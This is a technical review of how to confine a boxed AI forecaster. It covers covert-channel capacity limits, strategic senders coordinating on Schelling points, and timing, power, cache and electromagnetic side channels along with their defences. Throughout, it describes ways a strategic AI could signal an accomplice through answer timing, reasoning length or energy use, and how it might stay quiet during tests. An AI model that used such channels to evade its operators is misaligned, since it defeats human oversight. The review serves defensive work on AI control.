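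They also warn that a ratio can mislead. Suppose a system holds a random 10-bit password for each of 1,000 users and reveals one password. An adversary's chance of guessing all 1,000 passwords rises by a factor of 2¹⁰, from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still practically zero. If the adversary needs only one password, no matter whose, the chance rises by the same factor, from about one in a thousand to certainty.

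Another assumption is that the accomplice values a gamble at its average payoff. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) shows that the limit can fail when the accomplice averages payoffs in other ways. By its formula, ten bits can raise the value of the gamble by a factor of 2²⁰, rather than 2¹⁰, for a cautious accomplice who averages the square roots of the payoffs.

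*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) extends the counting to systems that exchange many messages with an observer. If fixed rules determine every output, the capacity is the logarithm of the number of outputs that the observer could see under the most revealing strategy. For systems with a finite number of internal states, Mestel proves that the leak grows either with the logarithm of the running time, which the paper calls "safe", or in direct proportion to the running time, which it calls "dangerous". A release schedule that can only slow down is in the safe class, while three-way answers that the forecaster chooses freely are in the dangerous class.

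### Why a small average leak isn't enough

These limits depend on the number of outputs or the min-capacity. Shannon's capacity, which is based on an average called mutual information, can't replace either measure. Dwork and colleagues remark that low mutual information doesn't ensure that very unlikely bad events stay very unlikely.

This matters when noise is added to the timing. If random delays with a spread of ten seconds hide signals of one second, the timing's Shannon capacity is only about 1.8 bits over 1,000 answers. One might conclude that the forecaster can multiply the chance of harm by at most 2^1.8, or about 3.5.

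But suppose traders panic if the average delay over all 1,000 answers is 1.5 seconds longer than usual. With an honest forecaster, the noise causes a panic in about one run in a million. If the forecaster delays every answer by one second, the chance rises to nearly 6%, more than 50,000 times as high.

The min-capacity of this noisy channel is about 56 bits, thirty times its Shannon capacity, so the Miracle Theorem easily allows such an increase. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*, Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) similarly find, for defences in general, that adding independent noise to each input performs poorly by this measure and that rounding does better. Releasing every answer on the hour is an extreme form of rounding.

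### The strategic confinement problem

In Lampson's confinement problem, a service could hide a customer's private data in the amount of its bill. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (Schroeder de Witt, 2026) considers a customer who can check only whether the amount is roughly plausible, which lets the service hide a few bits in the exact figure. An ordinary program has no reason to leak one part of the data rather than another, but a strategic service would use those bits for whatever harms the customer most, such as whether the customer is likely to default on a loan.

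The bill's recipient has to know which fact the bit refers to, but Schroeder de Witt argues that the sender and recipient may not need to discuss it. If both know which fact would be most damaging, that fact is the obvious choice, which game theorists call a Schelling point, and the message only has to give its value. Agreeing on the topic uses none of the channel's capacity, so in the extreme case a single bit is enough. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which language models reliably settled on the same conventions in coordination games.

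He concludes that a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if somebody also shows at least one of the following:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is smaller than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them. Entropy is the average number of bits it takes to convey the fact's value.

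Ordinary capacity limits often meet the entropy condition when the harm requires leaking a whole medical record, but rarely when it depends on one diagnosis.

Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that quantitative information flow already weighs leaks by their value to an adversary, but he argues that its models take the payoffs as given, whereas strategic agents choose which fact to send. This difference is smaller than it sounds, because a sender can't do better than a factor of 2 per bit by choosing its fact well. The Miracle Theorem holds for every non-negative gain function, and Issa and colleagues prove that the same limit applies even if the adversary decides which fact to guess after seeing the output.

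### Doubling the chance of harm

Both arguments accept the mathematical result that one bit can at most double the chance of harm. If that chance was one in a million, the customer has little to worry about, but if it was one half, the harm may become certain.

Dodis and Yu (2012), in *Overcoming Weak Expectations*, give an example from cryptography. A one-time pad encrypts a message by combining it with a random key of the same length. An attacker who has to say which of two messages was encrypted can only guess, and is right half the time. Learning one bit of the key, at a position where the two messages differ, only doubles the attacker's chance of being right, but that is enough to identify the message every time.

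Schroeder de Witt's entropy condition is too weak as stated. A yes/no fact that is equally likely to be true or false has an entropy of one bit. A channel that sends one bit but flips it 11% of the time has a Shannon capacity of half a bit, which meets the condition, yet the receiver learns the correct value 89% of the time. This channel would fail the stricter standard he sets elsewhere in the note, that the channel must carry almost no information about the harmful fact. Min-capacity gives the 89% directly, because it measures how much a channel can multiply the chance of a correct guess. Here the factor is 1.78, which raises the chance from 0.5 to 0.89.

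The Miracle Theorem also has a gap, because it doesn't allow negative payoffs. Suppose a client has a one-in-fifty chance of having an embarrassing diagnosis. A blackmailer who accused the client without any information would be right 2% of the time, so by the theorem one bit can raise that to at most 4%. But a false accusation would get the blackmailer arrested, so without the bit the blackmailer does nothing. If the bit reveals whether the client has the diagnosis, the blackmailer can safely threaten the client whenever it's real. The chance of harm stays within the theorem's 4% limit, but the bit has raised it from zero to 2%.

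A boxed forecaster needs no shared code to give a harmful answer, because everyone already knows what "yes" means. But a stranger wouldn't know what to make of an answer that arrives seventeen seconds into the hour, so a lack of shared knowledge gives some protection against messages coded in the timing. That protection is weaker if a copy of the same AI is running outside the box, since the copy might arrive at the same code independently.

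Operators would find it hard to test for such a code. They could pose as the accomplice and see whether the forecaster responds, but Schroeder de Witt points out that this stops working once AI agents can verify each other's identity. He also expects greater AI capability to favour the senders, because it helps overseers mainly to monitor and reduce channel capacity, while it helps agents turn whatever capacity remains into coordinated action.

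### Which questions fit in a few bits

A low-bandwidth oracle is most useful when the possible answers are easy to list and the right one is hard to find. A laboratory with 1,024 candidate compounds could ask which to test first, and the reply would take ten bits. But the oracle can't propose a compound that isn't on the list. It also can't write a report or a computer program, because even a one-kilobyte program takes about 8,000 bits.

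The operators can sometimes reward the oracle without a precise definition of success. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider an oracle that picks the most promising research project from a list. Funding only that project would leave nothing to compare it with, so they suggest that the operators also pay for a second project, picked at random, and reward the oracle according to how much better its own choice turns out, even if the judgement is subjective.

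Splitting a question to get around a tight limit on message length may be unsafe. Suppose that the operators trust messages of up to 5 bits and have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that each oracle might send half of a dangerous message, because both would gain if it got them released. They consider the split safe only if the operators can check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

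Checking removes the incentive to collude, but the two halves still have 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations, so the probability limit is the same as for one 10-bit answer. Forecasts also can rarely be checked this way in time.

Splitting a question into enough yes/no questions removes the restriction altogether. Twenty yes/no questions can single out one item among a million. An operator who asks the oracle in turn whether each bit of a program is a 1 will have a complete one-kilobyte program after about 8,000 yes/no answers.

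Dwork and colleagues describe a method in which an analyst tests many hypotheses against reserved data, and most of the tests confirm what the analyst expected. A complete record of the results can then be short, because it only has to list the unexpected ones.

The forecaster's operators could similarly write down their own forecast for each of the 1,000 questions and have the buffer release it on the hour unless the AI overrode it. If the AI may override only one forecast in the whole run, there are 1 + 1,000 × 2 = 2,001 possible records, or about 11 bits. With *p* at one in a million, the chance of harm is at most about one in 500. Allowing two overrides would raise the number of possible records to 2,000,001 and the calculated limit to about 2, which is no limit on a probability.

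The AI could then warn about one failing bank in six weeks, and its operators would make the other 999 forecasts themselves. A strategic AI would use its override on the question where a false answer would do the most damage.

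## Laboratory tests of constant-time and constant-resource execution

The limits on bits and on harm hold for a machine that shows outsiders only what its designers planned. A buffer on separate hardware controls what outsiders learn from the time an answer is released, but it doesn't hide the machine's activity during the hour from somebody who can read the power meter or run a program on the same chip. Constant-time execution is meant to hide that activity too, by performing the same operations in the same order regardless of the data. Constant-resource execution extends the idea to memory and energy. Programmers have written constant-time encryption software since the mid-2000s, and researchers have often tested whether it takes the same time on real chips.

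### Three rules for programmers

Brumley's review of constant-time programming, *SoK* (2026), traces timing attacks to 1996, when Paul Kocher showed that the running time of modular exponentiation, a calculation used in several encryption systems, can reveal a private key. The simplest method squares a number for each bit of the key and also multiplies it by another number if the bit is 1, so a key with more ones takes longer. Intel's *Guidelines for Mitigating Timing Side Channels Against Cryptographic Implementations* (2022) describe a fix in which the program multiplies at every bit, using 1 as the multiplier when the bit is 0. This takes three multiplications per bit, up from an average of one and a half.

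Constant-time programming now has three rules:

1. Protected data must not decide which instructions run next.
2. Protected data must not decide which memory addresses the program uses.
3. Protected data must not go into any instruction whose duration depends on the numbers it works on.

To follow the branching rule, a program can compute both possible results and then select one. The rule about addresses exists because processors keep recently used data in small, fast memories called caches, and a program can often tell which part of a table another program on the same machine has just read. Intel gives the example of a 256-byte table in the AES encryption standard, which fills four cache lines (the blocks in which a cache stores data). An attacker who learns which line the program used learns 2 bits about the key. Lookups like these have also repeatedly allowed attackers to recover full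 AES keys from GPUs, according to *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026).

The rule about instructions covers division on many processors and multiplication on some older ARM chips, where multiplying took two to five clock cycles depending on how many zeros a number began with.

Programmers have tried looser versions of the rules, and Brumley finds that attackers eventually exploited every one. For example, Intel used to let a memory address depend on a secret as long as the address stayed within one cache line, because no published attack could distinguish addresses within a line. The CacheBleed attack later recovered RSA keys from code that Intel had written this way.

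A compiler can also undo constant-time programming without warning. In a 2016 case, Microsoft's compiler turned a constant-time multiplication into code with a branch, and the branch exposed the private key. Intel therefore advises programmers to check the compiled code in the environment where they will use it.

### A neural network under trusted code

Nobody can rewrite a strategic AI the way programmers can rewrite an encryption routine, but if the AI is a neural network, the processor runs inference code that people wrote and can inspect. The network's weights are numbers that this code multiplies.

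A dense network uses all its weights for every token. Its inference code multiplies matrices of the same sizes each time, so the weights can change the results of a step but can't add, skip or delay one. Attention, the step in which each token draws on the earlier ones, takes longer as the text grows, but the extra time depends only on the token's position. The forecaster therefore loses most of its control over timing, unless it can write and run a script, which can wait for as long as the forecaster chooses.

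Between multiplications, a network applies an activation function to each number. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. An ordinary program might do this with a branch, whose timing can depend on the input. In *A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers*, Tyvodar, Rechberger and colleagues (2026) removed this variation from five common functions on a small ARM processor. They approximated the curved functions with a ratio of two polynomials, which requires the same additions and multiplications and one division for every input. Instead of branching, their code computes both possible results and uses a mask of ones or zeros to keep the right one. All five functions took exactly 108 clock cycles on every input they tested, and the approximations ran faster than the standard mathematical library.

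They also tested random delays, an earlier defence for the same functions, but an attacker who had first recorded the timing of known functions could still tell the functions apart. In *AdvProtego*, Yan, Chang and colleagues note that attackers now use machine learning to analyse such recordings, and that neural networks can recognise a pattern even when a delay has shifted it. They consider constant execution robust in some settings but think it often adds too much overhead for deep learning.

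Much of that overhead comes from giving up features that save work on easy text, because they make the amount of work depend on the text. The most obvious variable is the number of tokens. The forecaster's final answer is one word, but it may write thousands of tokens of reasoning first. If it can stop anywhere up to 4,000 tokens, it can choose among 4,000 durations, enough to convey about 12 bits per answer. To prevent this, the inference code can always generate 4,000 tokens and ignore everything after the forecaster's end marker. If the average question needs 1,000 tokens, this roughly quadruples the work.

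Many large models also use expert routing. They divide part of the network into experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) includes tests on models with 64 experts, of which each token uses four. These models have 2.51 billion weights but use only 0.43 billion per token, so running every expert for every token would require nearly six times as much arithmetic. A method that needs less arithmetic gives every expert a fixed number of places in each batch of tokens. Some places stay empty, and if the router assigns too many tokens to one expert, the code has to drop the excess. This fixes the amount of work, but the code still moves tokens to addresses that depend on the router's choices, which breaks the second rule.

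A model with early exit stops at an intermediate layer when its confidence is high enough. To hide this, the code can run the remaining layers anyway and discard the result, but early exit then saves no computation. If half the tokens used to exit halfway through, answers take a third longer on average. Software that skips multiplications by zero has the same problem when the zeros depend on the input. A fixed pattern of zeros in the weights doesn't reveal anything about the input, because the code skips the same multiplications for every token.

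In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in one pass. The number of tokens the large model accepts depends on how predictable the text is. Suppose it accepts two drafted tokens per pass on average and adds one of its own. Turning speculative decoding off then triples the number of passes. Keeping it on but allowing time for the large model to reject every drafted token gives the same speed as turning it off.

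The forecaster's operators can leave caching on within a single answer, because the cache grows by one entry per token. Reusing work from other people's prompts does reveal information, but the operators can prevent this by clearing the cache between questions. The machine then has to process any shared instructions again each hour, which is little extra work when it answers only one question an hour.

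The operators can keep all these features on if observers can see only the release time, because the hourly buffer already hides the features' effect on it. They need to turn the features off if someone might see the machine's power draw or share its hardware.

### Hiding memory addresses

A program can hide which entry of a table it needs by reading all of them. This works well for a 256-byte table, but not for a library of a million documents that a forecaster might search. Oblivious RAM hides the address with far less reading. In one common design, a trusted controller keeps the documents, encrypted, in a tree of small buckets:

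1. The controller assigns each document a random leaf of the tree and keeps the document somewhere on the path from the root to that leaf.
2. To fetch a document, it reads every bucket on the path.
3. It assigns the document a new random leaf.
4. It encrypts everything on the path again and writes it back, moving documents as far towards their own leaves as they can go.

Whichever document the forecaster asks for, an observer sees the controller read and rewrite one random path each time. The controller picks the leaves, so a strategic sender can't choose the path.

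A tree with about a million leaves has 21 levels. If each bucket holds four documents, fetching one document means reading 84 and writing 84, or 168 transfers. Doubling the library adds only one level. The controller also needs a private list of which leaf belongs to which document. If the list is too long for its private memory, the controller can store it in a smaller tree, which adds more transfers. The number of fetches remains visible, so the operators also have to keep it constant, for example at twenty per question, with dummy fetches added when a question needs fewer.

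Oblivious RAM is of little use for a neural network on its own. The network looks up each token in a table with one row per word fragment in its vocabulary, but its last layer already scores the entire vocabulary for every token it writes. Running that layer and reading the whole table takes about as much work as running the layer twice. For a model with 64 experts, an oblivious RAM tree would need seven levels, and fetching a single expert would take 56 transfers. Each token needs four experts, or 224 transfers, so reading all 64 takes less work.

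### Time protection in seL4

Even if a program follows all three rules, a second program on the same processor can interfere with its timing. The forecaster could use this interference to signal through a buffer that shared its processor.

Ge, Yarom and colleagues (2019), in *Time Protection*, argue that an operating system should prevent such interference just as it stops programs from reading each other's memory. They built the protection into seL4, a small operating-system core whose correctness researchers have proved mathematically. It separates groups of programs, called domains, in several ways:

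- When a processor core switches from one domain to another, seL4 clears the core's caches and other records of recent activity.
- Clearing takes longer if the outgoing domain has changed a lot of data, so seL4 always waits for the longest time that clearing could take.
- Clearing the large cache that several cores share would take too long. Each page of memory can occupy only one section of that cache, so seL4 gives different domains pages from different sections.
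- Each domain gets its own copy of the operating-system core, because shared code would also leave traces in the caches.
- Interrupts, the signals with which devices demand attention, can also carry a message. seL4 blocks one domain's interrupts while another domain is running.

Ge and colleagues designed one version for Lampson's confinement problem. It allows only one domain to run at a time, even on a processor with several cores. Domains running on different cores could otherwise send messages through their shared connections to memory, as Hu worried they could through the bus. Mainstream hardware couldn't strictly divide the bandwidth of these connections, and the limits Intel offered were too approximate to stop a covert channel.

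*Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning* (2022) measured how long it takes to switch between domains on an open-source processor with an added instruction for clearing the core. Each switch took about 3,000 extra cycles if the cache wrote every change to main memory immediately, and about 21,000 if it held changes to write later. At a billion cycles a second and a hundred switches a second, that is 0.03% or 0.21% of the processor's time. Letting only one domain run at a time can waste far more processor time, because cores that it can't use stay idle.

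No one has yet completely proved that the protection works. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reports that the seL4 team had planned to extend the existing proofs by tracking every memory address the system touches. The change broke the old proofs in more than 685 places, not counting those the team had already repaired. Trustworthy Systems' *Time Protection* notes that the mechanisms work only to the extent that the hardware lets software clear or divide the hardware's internal state.

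A buffer with its own hardware avoids most of this, so time protection is more useful when programs that don't trust each other have to share a machine.

### Clock speeds that depend on the data

The three rules fix the sequence of operations but not the processor's clock speed. Modern processors run faster when they have power and cooling to spare and slow down when they approach a limit. The power they use depends partly on the numbers they handle, because changing a bit from 0 to 1 or back takes energy.

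In 2022, the Hertzbleed researchers used this effect to attack SIKE, then a candidate for encryption that resists quantum computers. They targeted constant-time implementations from Cloudflare and Microsoft. Depending on the key, some inputs made the calculation produce long runs of zeros, so the processor used less power, ran at a higher frequency and finished sooner. The researchers measured this difference in time over a network and recovered full keys, in 36 hours from one implementation and 89 from the other. In *Hertzbleed Attack*, they also report confirming the effect on several generations of Intel and AMD processors. Intel says that all its processors are affected.

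Cloudflare and Microsoft made their software reject the inputs that caused the zeros, which slowed decryption by 5% and 11% respectively. A more general remedy is to turn off frequency boost, which keeps the processor at its base speed. The researchers don't recommend this because it makes the processor much slower, and on some systems the frequency may still depend on the data. Neither Intel nor AMD planned to change their processors' internal software. Other researchers soon broke SIKE completely with an unrelated attack, but follow-up work extended Hertzbleed to other encryption methods.

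A separate team found the same mechanism. *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022) shows that throttling turns a power side channel into a timing side channel. Intel had already changed its processors to hide detailed power readings from ordinary programs, but this doesn't help when execution time reveals the same information.

### GPUs at the power limit

AI chips spend much of their time close to their power limits. *CompPow* (2026) reports that large matrix multiplications can use all the power a GPU is allowed, and that the clock then slows to stay within the limit. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, give a simple approximation for a GPU in this state:

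running time ≈ energy used ÷ power limit.

Researchers compared their own program for a multiplication with Nvidia's best program for the same multiplication, running both on an Nvidia B200 limited to 1,000 watts. Their program took 0.6% more clock cycles but used 5.6% less energy and ran 5.19% faster. Counting clock cycles, a common way to check constant-time code, would have wrongly ranked Nvidia's program as faster.

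The numbers being multiplied can affect speed more than the choice of program does. The developers of Olmo-core, a system for training language models, discovered this by accident while comparing two methods of moving data between experts. One method seemed to make the multiplications faster, but the two tests had used different weights. With the same weights, the advantage disappeared.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* gives median times for the same multiplications run with different weights on one Nvidia B300. The grouped operation does eight multiplications together, as a mixture-of-experts model would.

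| Values of the weights | Grouped multiplication | Single large multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random, from a bell curve | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Random sign, same magnitude | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
| All the same number | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

Zeros cut the time by 39% in the grouped case and 21% in the single case. The developers made only five timed runs of each and didn't record power or clock speed, so they can't explain the reduction. Power limits are a plausible cause. In a separate stress test, B300s at their power limit slowed from 1,174 to 960 megahertz.

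Earlier work they cite fits this explanation. In a 2022 test, an older A100 GPU drew 67% more power on random numbers than on fixed ones and ran about 4% slower. A 2024 study found that the choice of numbers changed an A100's power draw by nearly 40%, but running time stayed the same to within about a microsecond. The researchers had chosen a matrix size that kept the chip away from its limit.

It is unclear how much the forecaster could affect its own energy use. It can't change its weights while it answers, but its intermediate results depend partly on what it writes in its reasoning. If the chip is at its power limit, using 1% more energy adds 24 seconds to a forty-minute computation. A forecaster that could choose any whole-second delay from 0 to 24 seconds would have 25 options, so it could reveal about 4.6 bits per answer even though the code performs the same operations every time.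 Such precise control seems hard to achieve, and none of these tests measured it. An hourly buffer would hide the delay anyway.

The operators can also fix the GPU's clock at a speed low enough that the GPU never reaches its power limit. If they ran it at 960 megahertz instead of the 1,174 it could otherwise run at, a forty-minute forecast would take about 49 minutes, which still fits into the hour. Energy use would then no longer affect the running time, but the power meter would still show how energy use varies.

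### Data that look like addresses

A processor can also break the rule about addresses even when the program follows it. Prefetchers are circuits that predict which data a program will need next and load them into the cache early. Most base their predictions on the addresses the program has already used. Apple's M-series processors also have a data memory-dependent prefetcher, which examines the data themselves. If a value looks like a memory address, the prefetcher may load the data at that address.

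*GoFetch*, a 2024 project, tested whether a prefetcher that treats values in memory as possible addresses would expose secrets in constant-time encryption programs. A secret number that happens to look like an address can leave a trace in the cache, even if the program only used it for arithmetic. On computers with Apple's M1 processor, the researchers recovered keys from four programs, two of them for encryption methods meant to resist quantum computers. The M2 and M3 showed similar behaviour. Intel's Raptor Lake processors also have such a prefetcher, but it is more selective and the same attacks don't work on it.

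Software can turn the prefetcher off on the M3 by setting a bit meant for data-independent timing, but this doesn't work on the M1 or M2. A developer later found another setting that works on those chips, though macOS didn't support it at the time. Encryption programs can also use blinding, so that an attacker can't make secret values look like addresses. Another remedy is to keep other people's programs off the machine, so that they can't observe the prefetcher's effects.

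A strategic sender would have an advantage over the GoFetch attackers because it produces its own values, whereas they had to find inputs that made an honest program produce the right ones. Blinding every number in a neural network would also be much harder than blinding a few numbers in an encryption program.

### Matrix units that skip and sleep

Intel's recent server processors include a matrix-multiplying unit called AMX, which lets them run neural networks without a GPU. In *THOR*, Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) timed AMX on matrices with different numbers of zeros. A program with 1,000 multiplications took 54,005 cycles on average when no values were zero, 45,953 when half were and 38,747 when all were.

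The difference remained when the researchers turned off frequency boost and fixed the processor's clock, so the cause isn't the same as in Hertzbleed. They suspect that the unit skips some of the work for zeros, and they found signs that it runs on its own clock. As a demonstration, they timed a one-layer network and worked out which of its 64 weights were zero. This took 50 minutes, without access to the network's answers.

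The effect was large only when the unit had been idle, so keeping it busy with occasional dummy work would almost remove the leak. Dizani and colleagues measured that this increased power use by 2.59% to 12.33%. The unit also runs faster because it is always ready.

Several of the same researchers studied the delay after idling in *GATEBLEED* (Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues, 2025). They traced it to power gating, which saves energy by switching off parts of a chip that aren't in use. AMX switches off in stages, and they identified five levels of delay in its first multiplication after a pause, up to 20,000 extra cycles. By timing its own multiplication, a program on the same core can tell how recently another program used AMX.

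That was enough to reveal several of the variations in a network's work. In their tests, the delays always revealed which expert a model had chosen, and they showed with 99.72% accuracy whether a network had exited early. The delays also showed with 81% accuracy whether a given text had been in a model's training data, because a model tends to be more confident about text it has seen and so exits earlier. An hourly buffer wouldn't prevent any of this, since the observer watches the chip instead of waiting for the answer.

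Lenovo released a firmware update in June 2024 that deals with the longest delays. Kalyanapu and colleagues consider it most practical to turn the unit off whenever the processor changes programs, so that every program starts with it in the same state. This raises power use by 2% to 12%, depending on how often the processor changes programs. But the unit is then cold at each start, which is when zeros affect timing most. Keeping the unit awake all the time should prevent both leaks.

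### What a passed test covers

One repeatable difference in timing proves that a system leaks, but a test that finds no difference covers only the chip, signals and inputs tested. Tyvodar and colleagues measured clock cycles on one type of microcontroller, for ordinary numbers and particular compiler settings. Their result doesn't cover power draw, and they warn that whole-program optimisation could reintroduce the branches. The A100 whose running time stayed constant was not near its power limit, and the same multiplication might have failed the test on a hotter or busier machine.

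Testers also have to test the right part of the system. Brumley examined how two widely used encryption libraries load a private key before any encryption begins, and found that both leaked information through their timing. The leak was several orders of magnitude stronger in BoringSSL, although its developers had set the stricter security standard.

*SILENT* (2025) concludes that programmers should measure running times even after following all three rules, because undiscovered factors may also affect timing. *Systematic Timing Leakage Analysis of NIST PQDSS Candidates* (2025) says that whether programmers should worry about effects such as frequency scaling depends on the hardware and on how much security they need.

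A strategic AI might not signal during a test. The operators could time the forecaster on 10,000 practice questions and find nothing, and it could still start signalling on a real one. With trusted inference code, they can test without relying on the forecaster's behaviour. They can feed their own numbers into the same multiplications, as the Olmo-core developers did with zeros and constants, and look for the values that change the time most. They can't try every combination, so the largest difference they find is a lower limit on what a network could cause if it controlled those values completely.

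## Physical measurements of shielding and levelled power use

An hourly buffer and a fixed clock speed do not stop somebody from measuring the electricity itself. A chip's power draw depends on its work and on the numbers it handles, and it has several physical effects that each need their own barrier. The supply current creates a magnetic field around the cable, and rapid changes in current give off radio waves. Almost all the energy ends up as heat, which makes the cooling fans speed up, and some electrical parts hum as the current through them varies.

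| What leaves the machine | What weakens it | What still gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Radio waves | A closed metal enclosure | Very little, unless a door, seam or cable leaks |
| Slow magnetic fields | Thick or magnetic metal, and distance | Much of the field close to the wall |
| Current on the power line | Filters for fast changes, batteries for slow ones | Changes too slow for the battery |
| Heat | Insulation or a tank of water, which only delay it | All of it, eventually |
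| Sound and vibration | Heavy walls and soft mountings | Mostly low-pitched sound and vibration |

### Decibels and capacity

Engineers rate barriers in decibels (dB). Every 10 dB divides a signal's power by ten, so 100 dB divides it by ten billion. Shannon's formula shows what this does to a channel with Gaussian noise:

*C* = *B* · log₂(1 + *S*/*N*) bits per second.

*B* is the width of the frequency band in hertz, and *S* and *N* are the signal and noise power at the receiver. If the signal is much weaker than the noise, the logarithm is almost proportional to *S*/*N*, so a 100 dB barrier divides the capacity by about ten billion. If the signal is still far stronger than the noise after crossing the barrier, the capacity falls by only log₂ 10¹⁰, or about 33 bits per second, for each hertz of bandwidth.

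The table gives the capacity of a band one megahertz wide.

| Signal compared with noise, before the barrier | No barrier | 60 dB | 100 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth as strong | 14,000 bits/s | 1 bit every 69 seconds | 1 bit every 8 days |
| Equally strong | 1 million bits/s | 1.4 bits/s | 1 bit every 1.9 hours |
| A million times stronger | 20 million bits/s | 1 million bits/s | 144 bits/s |
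| 100 trillion times stronger | 47 million bits/s | 27 million bits/s | 13 million bits/s |

With the 100 dB barrier, the forecaster could send about five bits in its whole thousand hours if its signal is the weakest, but it keeps more than a quarter of the capacity if its signal is the strongest. Calculating a limit on the leak therefore requires measuring how strongly the machine emits and working out how close a receiver could get, as well as measuring the shielding.

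### Shielding figures

TEMPEST is the US government's name for its work to stop equipment from revealing secrets through emissions. Public TEMPEST documents specify by how many decibels a shielded room should weaken signals. IEEE 299, the usual civilian standard, covers only how to test a room, so the buyer sets the target.

Interference Technology's *RFI Shielding Principles* (2015) lists the requirements of an older US National Security Agency (NSA) specification. Rooms lined with foil or metallised cloth typically meet these requirements. *TEMPEST Radio Frequency Interference (RFI) Shielded Enclosure* (2026), from the US Navy's construction command (NAVFAC), sets default minimums for rooms made of bolted steel-faced panels. ETS-Lindgren's *Welded Shielded Enclosures* (2025) gives the manufacturer's own figures for a stronger, welded room.

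| Type of room | Magnetic field at 1 kHz | Magnetic field at 10 kHz | Magnetic field at 10 MHz | Electric field | Radio waves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foil or cloth | 10 dB | 20 dB | 50 dB | 50 dB | 50 dB |
| Bolted panels | no figure | 20 dB | 50 dB | 60 dB | 60 dB |
| Welded | 26 dB | 60 dB | 120 dB | 120 dB | 120 dB |

The NSA's newer specification calls for as much as 100 dB of shielding at 10 gigahertz, according to In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*. To reach that level, a room needs shielding on all six sides and special doors, filters and pipe fittings. Many secure government rooms have only a layer of foil between two sheets of plasterboard, and builders drive screws through the foil when they put up the second sheet. These rooms often rely on their distance from the edge of the site for protection.

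The NSA's *National Security Agency Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994) calls for a transmitter inside the room, where possible, and a receiver outside. Testers search around the door, the air ducts, the filters and every joint they can reach, and the lowest attenuation they measure counts as the result for the whole room. Because the testers supply the transmitter, an AI can't distort the result by holding back its own signals.

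### Slow magnetic fields

At 1 kilohertz, the welded room weakens electric fields by 120 dB but magnetic fields by only 26 dB. An electric field moves charges in the metal until their own field cancels it, even if the outside field changes slowly. A magnetic field drives currents in the metal only while it is changing, and slower changes drive weaker currents, which cancel less of the field.

The skin depth of a metal is the thickness that absorbs 8.7 dB of an alternating field. In copper it is about 0.07 millimetres at 1 megahertz, 2 millimetres at 1 kilohertz and 65 millimetres at 1 hertz. A copper wall 3 millimetres thick would therefore absorb about 400 dB at 1 megahertz, although leakage through its seams would keep the actual shielding far below that. The same wall would absorb 13 dB at 1 kilohertz and less than half a decibel at 1 hertz.

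The forecaster has an hour for each question, so it could send a slow signal. If its workload rises and falls once a second, so does the magnetic field, and none of the figures above covers frequencies below 1 kilohertz. Distance helps more than metal at such low frequencies. The field of a small source falls with the cube of the distance, so moving the receiver from one metre away to ten reduces the signal's power by 60 dB. NAVFAC also suggests twisting the supply wires together about ten times per foot, so that the fields of the outgoing and returning currents largely cancel.

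### Power, cooling and the answer line

A sealed metal room would be useless to the forecaster's operators, because the room needs openings for electricity, cooling and the forecaster's answer.

A power-line filter lets the 50 or 60 hertz supply through and blocks higher frequencies. The NSA requires at least 100 dB of blocking from 1 kilohertz upwards, while NAVFAC's default requirement starts at 14 kilohertz. A filter that meets either requirement still cannot hide a slow change in how much power the computer uses. If the machine works harder for half of every second, the supply current rises and falls with the workload, and a filter that removed this variation would also remove the supply.

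Such changes can travel through a building's wiring. *Maya* (Pothukuchi, Pothukuchi and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which Shao and colleagues sent one bit every 33 milliseconds from four computers to a receiver 90 feet away in the same building. That is about 30 bits a second, far above the 1 bit a second that is acceptable in most settings under the Orange Book. In forty minutes, the four computers could send about 73,000 bits, six times as many as the forecaster could send in all 1,000 answers by choosing the second in which to release each one.

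Air gets in through a honeycomb of narrow metal tubes. Radio waves too long to fit across a tube die out as they travel along it, so NAVFAC requires each tube to be at least five times as long as it is wide. The answer can leave through a glass fibre in a similar tube. The fibre's cable must not contain any metal, not even a strengthening wire, because a conductor through the tube would carry signals past the shield.

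The fibre stops radio noise from leaving with the answer, but the sender still controls when the light goes on and how bright it is. The operators therefore also need the buffer, with its own light source, between the forecaster and anyone outside.

The same honeycomb lets out warm air and fan noise. NAVFAC's basic sound rating of 30 corresponds to a roughly thousandfold cut in sound power, and NAVFAC warns that TEMPEST rooms may need 45 or more. These ratings cover roughly the pitches of speech, so they give little information about how well a room blocks very low rumbles or ultrasound.

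### Levelling power at the source

Walls and filters do little against slow changes in power use, so operators have to reduce the changes themselves. A fixed clock speed removes only some of the variation. Dummy work can fill the quiet periods, and a battery can charge when the computer needs little power and discharge when it needs more.

A controller that keeps a computer's power draw constant by measuring it and then correcting it will always be slightly late. An early version of *Maya* (2019) explains that the power jumps each time the program starts a new kind of work and stays off target until the controller responds. These jumps stand out because the rest of the recording is flat, and they look much the same on every run.

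Maya steers power towards a random target instead. It works like this:

1. A generator produces a power curve by adding random noise to a wave. It keeps changing the wave's height, speed and average level at random.
2. Every 20 milliseconds, a controller compares the processor's actual power with the curve.
3. The controller then changes the clock speed, forces the processor to idle for part of the time, or runs a loop of pointless arithmetic. It also takes account of how the processor responded to earlier corrections.

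Pothukuchi and colleagues tested whether a neural network could identify what a computer was doing from power readings. They trained the network on recordings made with the defence running, so it could learn the defence's weaknesses. When the task was to identify web pages, they took the readings from a wall socket.

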